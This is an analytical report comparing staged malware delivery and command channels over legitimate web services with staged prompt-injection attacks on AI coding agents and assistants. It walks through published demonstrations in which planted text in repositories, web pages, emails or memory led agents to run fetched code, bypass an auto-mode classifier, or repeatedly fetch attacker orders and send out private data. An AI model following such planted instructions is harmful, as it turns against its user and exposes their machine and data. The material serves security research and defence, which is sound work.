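# Staged Remote Payloads in Prompt Injection Compared with Malware Command Channels

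## What are staged payloads, command channels and prompt injection?

Malicious software, or malware, often reaches a computer in parts. A small program arrives first, perhaps in an email attachment, and then downloads a harmful one from the internet. A staged payload is an attack like this, whose innocuous first part brings in a harmful later part. Much malware then keeps communicating with its operator over a command channel, which the attacker uses to send further orders to the compromised system. Security writers call this command and control, or C2.

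Some attacks on AI systems now follow a similar pattern. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files and web pages, runs commands and edits software on a user's behalf. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may be able to steer it, because the agent may follow instructions in that text as if they came from its user. In some of these attacks, the planted text is harmless by itself but leads the agent to a website, code repository or other online service that contains the harmful part. Defenders have fought the malware version for many years, but it is unclear how much of their experience applies to coding agents, because language models and operating systems treat what they receive very differently.

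### Why malware comes in stages

*Onkod* (Alvarez, 2013), an analysis of one downloader, described these opening programs as small, simple files that exist only to fetch the main malware, which always has more features. "Loader" and "dropper" are looser names for much the same thing. Krebs on Security (2024) described both as tiny, custom-made programs that quietly install other malware. Such programs give security software little evidence of malice, because they need not contain code for stealing passwords or encrypting files, and legitimate installers also download files. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024), a report on an international police operation against these tools, added that a dropper becomes inactive or deletes itself once the payload is in place.

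Splitting an attack into stages also divides the evidence. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entry *Multi-Stage Channels* (2017) warns that attackers will probably host the stages separately, with no shared infrastructure. An investigator who captures the downloader and blocks its server may therefore learn nothing about the server behind the next stage. Some malware also uses the early contact as a filter. For example, a program called BACKSPACE checks with one server whether it should connect to another, where the more conspicuous activity takes place.

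The attacker can also change the payload on the remote server after the downloader has reached its victims. They can replace the payload with a newer program or remove it when an investigation starts, which leaves an analyst who arrives late with only the downloader and an empty address.

### Channels, dead drops and stolen data

To avoid notice, attackers commonly make a command channel look like normal, expected traffic, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. One way is to use a legitimate web service with many honest users, such as GitHub, Google Drive or Telegram. MITRE's *Web Service* (2017) explains that computers on the victim's network probably connect to these services already, so a little more of the same traffic does not stand out. The services also tend to encrypt their connections, which hides the content from anyone watching the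 network.

A dead drop uses the same services less directly. In espionage, the term means a hiding place where one spy leaves a message for another so that the two never meet. In malware, a dead drop, or dead drop resolver, is public content, such as a forum post, where the malware finds the address of its real control server. According to the dead drop entry in MITRE's *Web Service* (2020), this can hide the real server from analysts who take the malware apart, and it lets the attacker move that server at any time. BLACKCOFFEE, for example, read its server's address from Microsoft's TechNet site. MITRE notes that if defenders discovered or shut down the server, the attackers could post a new address on TechNet and keep control of the infected machines.

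All of this depends on persistence, which means that an attacker's foothold outlasts the session in which it was established. On an ordinary computer, the foothold must survive restarts, changed passwords and similar interruptions.

The aim is often exfiltration, the theft of data over a network. Stolen data may leave over the command channel or by another route. The hacking group MuddyWater, for example, has used one server to supply scripts and another to receive data, so a defender who finds the command channel may not have found the route the stolen data takes.

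### What a coding agent does in a normal task

A coding agent pairs a language model with software that lets the model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or search the web. The software carries out that request, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

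Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, describes an ordinary case. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits the code and runs the tests again. It can use any command that the user could run from the same terminal. How much of this the user approves depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, it asks far less often, and a classifier checks most of its actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

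The software appends every result to the prompt, so a stranger's web page ends up in the same text as the user's request.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a web form that expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which is data, so the database engine never runs the data as a command, whatever the attacker enters.

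A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and at that level it does not distinguish instructions from data. David C therefore called the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C argued that with language models, developers can make the attack less likely and less damaging but may never remove it.

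Developers label each part of a prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these labels affect how a model internally represents roles. They trained a classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text wrapped in five different role labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The style of the writing was enough for those passages to register as reasoning, and the labels made almost no difference. The average probability assigned to the reasoning role was 85% with the correct labels, 83%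 with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Not every planted instruction works. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, a simple fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against most models, and 26% of the time against the weakest. The researchers attribute this resistance largely to models having memorised familiar attacks. If they are right, a model's low failure rate on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that the delimiters, role labels and written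 warnings now in use are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection was named in 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing the prompt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this the direct form. In indirect prompt injection, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to the attack: a user who sets a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults, which influences the agent's behaviour without authority to direct it.

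The user may see nothing wrong, since the attacker can hide or disguise the text, as MITRE's *Indirect* points out. One poisoned page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it. Brodt and colleagues cite three conditions for data theft from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection: the system reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside world. A coding agent with web access meets all three during normal work on a private project.

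### Fetched code and fetched instructions

A prompt injection can put all of its instructions in the planted text, or it can make the agent fetch a later stage. Most of the comparison with malware depends on whether that later stage is code or plain-language instructions. Code runs as ordinary software once the agent starts it, whereas the model itself interprets and carries out plain-language instructions.

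| | Fetched code | Fetched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First text | A project's setup notes lead the agent to install an extra component | A project's notes send the agent to a web page for further guidance |
| Fetch | The agent downloads the component and starts it | The agent opens the page, and the page's text joins the prompt |
| Action | The program collects stored passwords | The model uses the agent's own tools to find private files and send them out |

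When the payload is fetched code, the agent only delivers it. The model has no further part in the attack once the program is running, and the program may keep running after the user closes the agent. Brodt and colleagues note that such code may start a separate, conventional attack with its own stages. The malware record should apply to that attack largely unchanged.

An attack that uses fetched instructions does not need to deliver a new program, because the model carries out the text. Brodt and colleagues list the outcome as non-deterministic, whereas an operating system's response to a command is deterministic. The same page may succeed against an agent once and fail the next time because the model refuses or misreads it, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. The defender's difficulty is that an attacker can reword a paragraph indefinitely without changing its effect, whereas security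 software can scan a program and compare it with known samples. For this reason, David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. The harmful actions also come from the same agent that is doing the user's legitimate work.

A single attack can use both prompt injection and malware. For example, a fetched page may direct the agent to download a program, at which point the attack passes from the model to the operating system. Classifying each stage by what carries it out is therefore more reliable than assigning the whole attack to one class.

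### One later stage or a continuing channel

An agent that fetches one page and acts on it has received a staged payload, but it is not yet under anyone's continuing control. The attacker can change the page's contents only until the agent fetches it. A command channel requires repeated contact, so that the attacker can send new orders in response to what has happened since the last ones.

Brodt and colleagues write that such a channel in an AI system requires a foothold that persists and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet. Claude Code, a coding agent, starts each session without the previous conversation, but Anthropic explains that it always loads the project's instruction file and the notes it has saved to memory. An attacker's instruction in either place would return every session, giving the attacker a persistent foothold. If the instruction sent the agent back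 to a page the attacker controls, the attacker could put a new order there for each visit. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes this arrangement, in which the agent uses its own tools to retrieve and carry out the attacker's orders. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, by a security researcher who has built a demonstration, contrasts it with classical command and control because every order is in natural language.

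A command channel that runs through the model is different from one that belongs to fetched code. If an agent installs ordinary malware that then contacts its own control server, there is a command channel, but the model is not part of it. Brodt and colleagues make this distinction in their review of thirty-six incidents and studies of promptware, their name for prompt injections that behave like malware across several stages. They count only two as having a command channel that runs through the model. In one of the two, the foothold lasted only for a session, so they seem to apply their persistence condition less strictly than they state it. Even within one session, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for a single request has plenty of time to check for new orders.

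### Detection, takedown and attribution

For a defender, the comparison raises three main questions. One is whether anyone can detect the attack in network traffic, the machine's behaviour or the fetched material when the agent visits websites and runs commands as part of its normal job.

Another question is whether takedown works. Takedown is the removal or disabling of the content, accounts or servers that an attack depends on. On a legitimate web service, it usually falls to the provider, who will want evidence that the content or account serves an attack. An analyst can gather that evidence about a suspicious program by running it in isolation and recording what it does. Abuse may be harder to show for a page of plain language, which may look like documentation until an agent acts on it.

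The last question is attribution, which means identifying who is behind an attack, from the account used to the person, group or state responsible. It is hard to say whether a few paragraphs on a public website give investigators as much evidence as a malware program and its control servers do.

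## How has malware used legitimate web services?

Attackers who control a botnet, a network of infected computers, need a way to send it orders. For years this command channel was a weak point. Goodin (2009), in *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel*, explained that it cost money to maintain and could leave clues that led police to the operators. Some operators had moved to chat systems such as ICQ to avoid these problems. In August 2009, a researcher found an operator who was using Twitter.

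### Orders from a Twitter account

Robertson (2009), in *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*, reports that Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks, a network security company, found someone using a Twitter account to control a couple of hundred PCs, mostly in Brazil. He had been investigating unrelated attacks that knocked Twitter offline the week before. Each tweet looked like gibberish but decoded to links where the infected machines could download malware updates. Twitter promptly suspended the account. Peters (2009), in *Who Are These Followers and Followees of the Twitter Botnet?*, called this the first known botnet to take orders from a micro-blog.

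The idea was at least two years old by then, as Kartaltepe, Morales and colleagues (2010) noted in *Social Network-Based Botnet Command-and-Control*. They obtained a sample of the malware and ran it against their own server because the real account was gone. The sample read the account's feed, followed the links to a compressed file on a separate server, and ran the contents, which tried to collect information about the user. When the researchers gave it a feed that did not work, it tried a second account on another social network, Jaiku, then looked up a web domain, and then showed no further network activity. Jaiku had deactivated the second account and nobody had registered the domain, so the botnet had no working fallback.

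Nazario had found the channel by "digging around", and Kartaltepe and colleagues concluded that defenders needed more dependable methods. Since the traffic looked ordinary, they built a filter that a social network could run on its own messages, and tested it on 4,000 real tweets and 400 artificial encoded commands. The filter made no mistakes with standard encodings, because encoded text has few spaces and very long "words". It did much worse when they mixed less standard encodings with ordinary words, and they accepted that a command phrased in natural language could get past even a human reader. Orders to a coding agent are already in natural language, so a filter of this kind would detect very few of them.

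The method took time to spread. Almost a year after Nazario's discovery, Prince (2010), in *Botnet CnCs*, still described it as "quite rare".

### Espionage groups on TechNet, Twitter and GitHub

In May 2015, Microsoft and the security company FireEye described how APT17, a Chinese state-backed group, was using TechNet, Microsoft's site for IT professionals. The group's malware, BLACKCOFFEE, was a backdoor, which gives an attacker remote access to a computer. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Threat Group Uses Microsoft’s TechNet Portal to Host C&C IPs* reported that APT17 had used BLACKCOFFEE since at least 2013, and that the dead drops for its newer version were encoded addresses in TechNet profiles and forum threads. One address was in a post that seemed to offer useful help with another user's problem. The group opened its own accounts rather than breaking into the site, and MITRE (2017) records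 that it wrote biographies and joined forum discussions to make the accounts look genuine.

Microsoft and FireEye replaced the attackers' address in the posts with that of a server under their own control and locked the accounts so that APT17 could not change it back. Infected machines then contacted this server, which let the two companies observe the malware and identify its victims. Microsoft could do this because it ran the website. A security company acting alone would first have had to persuade the site's owner to cooperate.

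APT29, a group linked to Russian intelligence, used Twitter and GitHub together to send orders to its HAMMERTOSS backdoor, which the security company Mandiant described in July 2015. The backdoor worked out a new Twitter handle to check each day. *Flying Under the Radar* (2024), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future on the abuse of GitHub, explains that the operators could register the day's handle and post a link to a GitHub page of innocent-looking images with encrypted orders inside.

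MITRE ATT&CK classes HAMMERTOSS as one-way communication, in which commands reach the malware through a web service but the output does not return by the same route. It lists this separately from dead drops and two-way channels. The output may travel through a different service, as it did with SLUB, a backdoor that Trend Micro reported in 2019. SLUB read its commands from a text snippet on GitHub and posted the output to a private channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service. Every infected computer ran whatever was in the snippet, so the operators could not send a command to just one victim. Researchers also had a record, in the Slack channel, of what the operators were interested in.

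### APT41 and the 3CX compromise

According to MITRE, APT41's KEYPLUG backdoor got its server addresses from encoded text in posts on two technology forums. The group updated the posts frequently. APT41 spies for the Chinese state and also commits crimes for profit, which Google says may be outside state control. *Does This Look Infected?* (Brown, Ta and colleagues, 2022) describes a months-long APT41 campaign that Mandiant first saw in May 2021, when it responded to an intrusion into a US state government's network.

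GitHub served the same purpose in the 3CX compromise, which the security company SentinelOne reported in March 2023. The attackers tampered with 3CX's desktop application for business telephone calls, so customers received the malware inside a program they already trusted. The malware then downloaded icon files from a GitHub repository, each with an encrypted control-server address appended. According to Recorded Future, researchers attributed the attack to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Neither stage would have looked strange to a network administrator, because the application came from a known supplier and the downloads were small images from GitHub.

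APT41 also used Google Calendar to control malware. In October 2024, Google's threat intelligence group found a hacked government website distributing the malware to other government bodies, according to the Google report that Paganini (2025) quotes in *China-linked APT41 used Google Calendar as C2 to control its TOUGHPROGRESS malware*. The malware exchanged commands and results with its operators through events in a calendar they controlled. Although Google runs Calendar, it discovered the campaign through the hacked website. Google removed the calendars, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hacking Group APT41 Exploits Google Calendar to Target Governments* also covered the case. The group had also used free web hosting to distribute malware since August 2024, according to *APT41 Recent Activities*, an advisory from IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator.

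### Four uses of a service

The web services in these cases did quite different jobs. Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) sorts these jobs into four types, which malware can combine. The percentages in the table come from the same study and refer to the malware families that used a legitimate service. A family is a set of related malicious programs, usually versions of one original.

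| Use | What the service does | Share of these families | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full command channel | Passes orders and results between attacker and malware, which never connect directly | 29% | GIMMICK, on Google Drive |
| Dead drop | Holds the address of the real control server | 24% | Vidar, on Mastodon profiles |
| Payload delivery | Stores a later stage for the malware to download | 27% | GuLoader, on Google Drive |
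| Data theft | Receives the stolen data | 47% | Snake Keylogger, on Telegram |

Malware only needs to read from a service to use it for a dead drop or a payload, so almost any site with public content will work. Data theft requires a service that the malware can write or send to, and a full command channel requires both reading and writing. Malware that uses a dead drop connects to the attacker's own server as soon as it has the address, so a defender who misses the first connection may still notice the second. With a full command channel, the infected machine never connects to the attacker's server.

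One program may use several services in turn. PrivateLoader, for example, looked up its server's address on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and then downloaded its final payload from Discord or the Russian social network VK.

### How common is it?

Recorded Future examined more than 400 malware families, using data from 2021 and 2022. Most came from Triage, its sandbox for running suspicious files in isolation. A quarter of the families abused a legitimate service as part of their infrastructure, and 68.5% of those used more than one. MoqHao, for example, read its server details from user profiles on six sites, including Pinterest and the film review site Rotten Tomatoes.

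Infostealers, which collect passwords and other data and send them to the attacker, used legitimate web services most often. About 37% of them did, compared with 14% to 17% for each of the other main types of malware. Recorded Future suggests that infostealers need little infrastructure beyond somewhere to send the data. Criminals also sell them to buyers who have few technical skills and want something easy to set up. Among the infostealers that used a legitimate service, 72% used it to receive stolen data and only 9% used it as a full command channel. Backdoors and remote access tools, which serve longer intrusions, used a full channel in 38% of cases.

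Cloud storage was the most common type of service, used by 43 malware families. Messaging applications followed with 30, email with 14 and social media with 13. Telegram made up two thirds of the messaging cases, nearly all of them infostealers.

Some of the finer percentages are based on very few programs. The study reports that 71% of the loaders and droppers that abused a service used it for payload delivery. But only 14% of the 50 loaders and droppers it covered abused any service, so the 71% represents five programs out of seven. The figure that half of mobile malware used dead drops is based on about three programs out of six. The report is also unclear about what its percentages are shares of. In places it describes them as shares of all malware families, which cannot be right for the 47% in the table because only 25% of all families abused any service.

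The study counts malware families, so a program that infected a million computers has the same weight as one that infected ten. It leaves out ransomware and cryptocurrency miners because they rarely have control servers of their own. Recorded Future also warns that its data are biased towards known threats. This bias probably makes 25% too low an estimate for all malware, because researchers are less likely to collect a program that hides well behind Google Drive.

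Recorded Future believes the practice is growing but says the lack of comparable reports makes a trend hard to demonstrate. The closest earlier figure is from 2016, when the security company Anomali found that 9% of malware samples could use legitimate services for command and control. Samples are individual files, and one malware family can have thousands, so the difference between 9% of samples and the later 25% of families does not measure growth. The other evidence consists of examples. Agent Tesla, a long-established infostealer, gradually added support for these services until it sent stolen data almost entirely through Discord, Telegram and email. The espionage group BlueBravo moved from Trello, Firebase and Dropbox to Notion and then to Microsoft OneDrive.

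### GitHub as a special case

GitHub is especially relevant because coding agents routinely visit it. The 2024 report found that payload delivery was the most common malicious use of GitHub, which fits a site for distributing code. Netskope, another security company, calculated that 7.6% of malware downloads from cloud applications in 2022 came from GitHub.

In many of these cases, the victim's computer already had a downloader on it, and GitHub only stored the next stage. In others, the infection began on GitHub. Researchers at Leiden University found thousands of repositories with fake demonstrations of security flaws, some of which contained malware. They estimated that a person looking for a genuine demonstration could have up to a 10.3% chance of getting malware. In September 2022, CrowdStrike reported that newly created accounts had edited the wiki of a legitimate project so that its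 main download link led to malware. Visitors had good reason to trust the project, but strangers could edit its wiki, and the attack reached thousands of machines.

Dead drops were also common on GitHub. Recorded Future points out that GitHub has difficulty recognising them because a web address in a text file gives little sign of its purpose. It adds that the Drokbk malware could find a replacement if GitHub closed the first account. Full command channels were fairly rare and mostly used by state groups. Data theft was also less common, perhaps because GitHub limits file sizes and sending data to the site looks more suspicious than reading from it.

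### What attackers gain and what limits them

Legitimate services offer attackers convenience as well as concealment. An attacker does not have to register a domain, obtain a security certificate or pay for hosting, and the provider maintains the infrastructure. Opening an account usually requires little proof of identity. GitHub does not ask for a credit card, which Recorded Future considers an advantage even for well-funded groups, because untraceable payments take time and effort to arrange.

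The same conveniences leave investigators with less evidence. Investigators often link attacks by comparing domain registrations and certificates, but an attack that uses a legitimate service may have none to compare. They then have to rely more on the malware itself and the traces it leaves on infected machines. Lists of known malicious addresses are also less useful, because a security company can't add Google Drive to one without blocking legitimate users.

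Attackers also give up some control. They must work within the service's limits, such as GitHub's block on files over 100 megabytes in ordinary repositories. The provider can see what they store and may employ people to look for abuse. Recorded Future describes GitHub's teams as very responsive, while Valve, which owns the gaming platform Steam, was much less so. When researchers told Steam that the Vidar infostealer was using its profiles as dead drops, the platform prioritized its users' freedom to share information on their profiles.

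Public services can also expose the attacker. A GitHub repository keeps a history of every change, and in 2023 a mistake by the North Korean group APT37 let researchers read about previously unknown targets and methods. In January 2022, Malwarebytes analysed a Lazarus Group campaign against job seekers that used GitHub as a full command channel. The malware contained the account name, repository name and access token in readable form, and the repository held the results from infected machines. A private server would have revealed less to anyone who had only the malware.

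A company can block an entire service on its own network if its staff do not need it, and Recorded Future counts this among attackers' main difficulties. An accountancy firm may be able to block GitHub, but a software company can hardly do so, because its programmers and their coding agents need it.

### Attacks on software developers since 2025

MITRE last revised its dead drop entry in September 2026, and several recent additions are attacks on software developers. GlassWorm, first reported in October 2025, spread through Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions. It kept encoded data in Google Calendar and details of its servers on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. Mini Shai-Hulud, from 2026, compromised packages on npm, the main registry of reusable JavaScript code. If it loses its usual control server, it can search GitHub's public record of code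 changes for a new address.

The technique has changed little since BLACKCOFFEE. Vidar was already using Steam and Telegram at the time of Recorded Future's study, and it was still using both for dead drops in 2026. The larger change is in where the malware arrives. Coding agents work on machines that get software from extension marketplaces and package registries, and an agent may install a package as part of its task.

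### AI services as relays for ordinary malware

Malware has also used AI services. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that exchanged messages with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build AI assistants into their own products. The malware collected encrypted commands from OpenAI's servers, ran them on the infected computer and posted the encrypted results back, which made this a full command channel in Recorded Future's terms.

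Microsoft's incident response team found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion that had lasted several months, apparently for espionage. The investigators were searching the infected machines for Microsoft programming tools that had loaded unusual libraries, and one of the files they found led them to the backdoor.

The attackers behind SesameOp used OpenAI's interface only to store and relay messages. The malware did not use artificial intelligence, although one of its components has "OpenAIAgent" in its name. OpenAI disabled an access key and an account that it believed belonged to the attackers, and a review confirmed that the account had not used any of the company's models. Microsoft says the attackers exploited no flaw in the interface, which OpenAI already planned to retire in August 2026. Apart from the choice of provider, the case closely resembles APT41's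 use of Google Calendar.

Malware could also communicate through a chatbot that can open web pages. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) demonstrated this with xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers wrote a test program that acted as malware on an infected computer. The program got the chatbot to visit a website they controlled and return an order from it, and it sent information about the computer to the website by the same route. On the victim's network, the traffic looked like a visit to a popular AI service. Check Point reported the findings to Microsoft and xAI, and did not claim that anyone had been attacked this way.

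The program differed from SesameOp mainly in needing no account or access key. OpenAI could cut off SesameOp by disabling both, but a provider that lets anonymous visitors use its chatbot has nothing comparable to disable. The provider could require people to sign in or restrict which pages the chatbot opens, though both would affect honest users. The attacker still needs a website for the chatbot to visit, and defenders who identify that site can try to have it removed. The chatbot hides the site from the victim's network, but the provider's systems fetch the page and could keep a record of the visit.

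Neither SesameOp nor Check Point's demonstration is a prompt injection against a coding agent. In SesameOp, no AI model read the attackers' commands. In Check Point's demonstration, a program already on the victim's computer prompted a model to read the attacker's page, then carried out the command. Both attacks began on an infected computer, whereas an attack on a coding agent can begin on a clean one.

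## Which staged attacks on AI agents have been published?

Most public knowledge of staged attacks on AI agents comes from researchers who attacked their own machines or accounts and described the results. These demonstrations can prove that an attack works against one product with particular settings, but they seldom show how often it would succeed. Demonstrations of fetched code have mostly targeted coding agents. The main demonstrations of fetched instructions targeted a chatbot and personal assistants, so there is less evidence about how a coding agent would respond to fetched instructions.

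### Early attacks that fetched a program

Some early demonstrations used the AI model only to gain initial access. Brodt and colleagues describe one from October 2024 against Claude Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's model operate a desktop computer, and one from August 2025 against Devin, an AI software engineer. In both, the agent visited a web page with planted text and ended up running a program. Conventional malware then provided the command channel and persistence, so the attacker had to mislead the model only once. In the Devin attack, the malware was Sliver, a tool that security testers use to control machines remotely.

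NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a test that the company's researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They created a fake data analysis library on GitHub and then posed as an outside contributor. They first filed an issue, which is a public report of a problem, and claimed in it that reproducing a certain error required running a command. The command would download and start a harmful program. A demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent ran it after the user asked for help with the project's open issues. Cursor, an AI code editor, recognised the risk, warned the user and refused to run the command.

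The researchers then moved the download from the text to a software package. They submitted a pull request, a proposed change to a project, that would make the library depend on this package. When the user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change. The installation fetched and started the harmful program. This gave the researchers a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it.

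Cursor refused the download when it was visible in the issue but triggered it when it was inside a package. This suggests that staging can defeat a safeguard that checks only the text the model has read. The evidence is limited because NVIDIA reports one outcome for each version and no success rates. NVIDIA also assumed that the user had let Cursor run commands without asking.

### A clean repository and a DNS record

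NVIDIA's attack left a harmful package that a careful reviewer could find. In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in which the repository contained no harmful code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how they kept the later stage in a Domain Name System (DNS) record. DNS mainly translates website names into numerical addresses, but its records can also hold short pieces of text.

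The demonstration began with a developer asking Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The project's notes described an ordinary first-time setup, and its software would not work until that setup was complete. Claude Code installed the required components, tried to use the software and got an error message that pointed to the setup step, so it ran that step. The setup script looked up the DNS record and ran the text in it as a command, which opened a reverse shell to the attacker's server. The developer's screen showed two lines about a routine setup.

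The attacker then had the developer's permissions, including access to any passwords and keys stored in the working environment. They could also have installed a more durable means of access before the connection closed. The command that opened the connection never entered Claude Code's context, because the script fetched it and passed it straight to the operating system.

Anyone who controlled the DNS record could replace the payload without touching the repository, so neither the project's history nor a second review of its files would show the change. In Recorded Future's terms, this is payload delivery rather than a dead drop, because the record held the command itself. The "downloader" was a short setup script that looked like many legitimate ones.

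Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful attack and give no success rate. They treat the setup step as already authorised, so the result may not apply to someone who approves each command by hand. But that person would have seen a request to run the project's documented setup and might well have agreed.

How much this attack depends on AI is also debatable. Hall and Engelbrecht call it indirect prompt injection, but Claude Code was still pursuing its user's goal, not the attacker's. The user wanted the project to run, and the notes explained how. A person who followed the same notes by hand would have opened the same connection. A model better at telling instructions from data might still have opened it, because following the project's instructions was part of the task. The agent mainly removes the delay in which a person might have become suspicious and read the script.

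### Later tests with fetched code

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. In up to 80% of his attempts, the agent fetched further material and ran his code. Claude Code was using Anthropic's Opus 5 model in auto mode, where a classifier is supposed to block risky actions, but the classifier did not prevent the attack. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The 80% figure is his best result, not an average, and he chose both the page and the request. Even so, the result shows that a recent model with default settings could fail repeatedly.

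The first text can be in a planted instruction file instead of on a website. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that such files had hijacked both Codex and Claude Code in its own tests (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

The later stage in the 0DIN demonstration could change after someone had approved it, and the same can happen without prompt injection. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini agent that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one. Plugin marketplaces try to prevent this by tying each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, dates the disclosure to September 2026 and explains that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched it. The replacement needed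 no action from the user.

Plugin4Shell was an ordinary software flaw that attackers could exploit without misleading a model. Developers can add the missing check, and AIR told users to update their agents. No comparable check exists for the 0DIN attack, in which the agent ran the exact setup script in the repository.

### ChatGPT and the GitHub issues

The first known command channel that ran through an AI model dates from October 2024 and targeted ChatGPT. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration in which ChatGPT opened a web page with planted instructions and saved them to its memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Following the saved instructions, ChatGPT repeatedly returned to GitHub to read new commands, which the attacker posted as issues.

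The first injected text contained only instructions for collecting orders from GitHub, where the attacker could write new ones long after the user had closed the original page. These instructions persisted in ChatGPT's memory, and no program ever reached the user's computer.

Rehberger also ran this demonstration. According to his account, *AI Domination* on Embrace The Red, the test orders were harmless. One changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another made ChatGPT generate an image based on what it remembered about the user. He reported the work to OpenAI in early October 2024 and recommended, among other things, that ChatGPT ask for confirmation before saving a memory.

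HAMMERTOSS had also collected its orders from GitHub almost a decade earlier, but those orders were encrypted, and a program decrypted and ran them. ChatGPT's orders were in plain text that anyone who opened the GitHub page could read. ChatGPT was also a much less valuable target than a developer's computer, because it could reveal or change what it knew about a user but had no access to the user's terminal or project files. The demonstration shows that the parts of such a channel work together, but not how long the channel would have lasted on a stranger's account or whether a coding agent would have kept returning for orders.

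OpenAI's later fixes suggest that memory remained a weak point. Brodt and colleagues list a January 2026 attack called ZombieAgent, which hid instructions in an email or file, stored them in ChatGPT's memory and could spread to other users. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Radware reported the underlying problems to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. Brodt and colleagues do not count ZombieAgent as having a command channel.

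The other command channel in their survey is Reprompt, also from January 2026, in which Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server during a single session. Microsoft Copilot is a general assistant, separate from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, so neither channel ran through a coding agent.

### Agent Commander

In March 2026, Rehberger published Agent Commander, a control server for hijacked AI agents. His blog, Embrace The Red, describes tests on OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, which are personal assistants that can handle email, files and websites. They can also run commands, so they are closer to coding agents than the 2024 version of ChatGPT was, but they are not mainly used for software development.

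Each assistant read the planted text during normal work. Kimi Claw analysed a document, NanoClaw visited a website, and OpenClaw received an email without its owner doing anything. The text made the assistant schedule a recurring task to return to Rehberger's server for instructions. In OpenClaw, the attack could use an existing routine that ran every thirty minutes by default. Because the assistant made these visits on its own schedule, Rehberger did not need to install any malware. He also found that the owner could easily remain unaware of the visits.

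The later stage consisted of goals in ordinary language. In one test, Rehberger asked OpenClaw to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server, and the assistant worked out the necessary steps. Conventional malware can usually do only what its author programmed it to do or run commands its operator supplies. An operator who can describe a goal instead needs less technical skill, so Rehberger expects more people to be able to carry out complex attacks.

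Control through a language model was also less dependable. One OpenClaw agent noticed the planted text while summarising its daily notes, some time after the attack began. Another followed the recurring instructions for a while, then ignored them entirely. In other cases, the agents followed only part of their instructions. Rehberger saw this most often with the initial text meant to hijack the agent.

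An attacker would therefore find it harder to plan around a group of hijacked assistants than around a conventional botnet. An infected PC that stops responding has probably gone offline or lost its malware, but an assistant may stay in contact and still leave an order half done. This helps defenders only a little, because the agent that noticed the text did so by chance, during a task unrelated to security. Half-finished orders can also do damage, and Rehberger warns that attackers may lose control of what their own attacks do.

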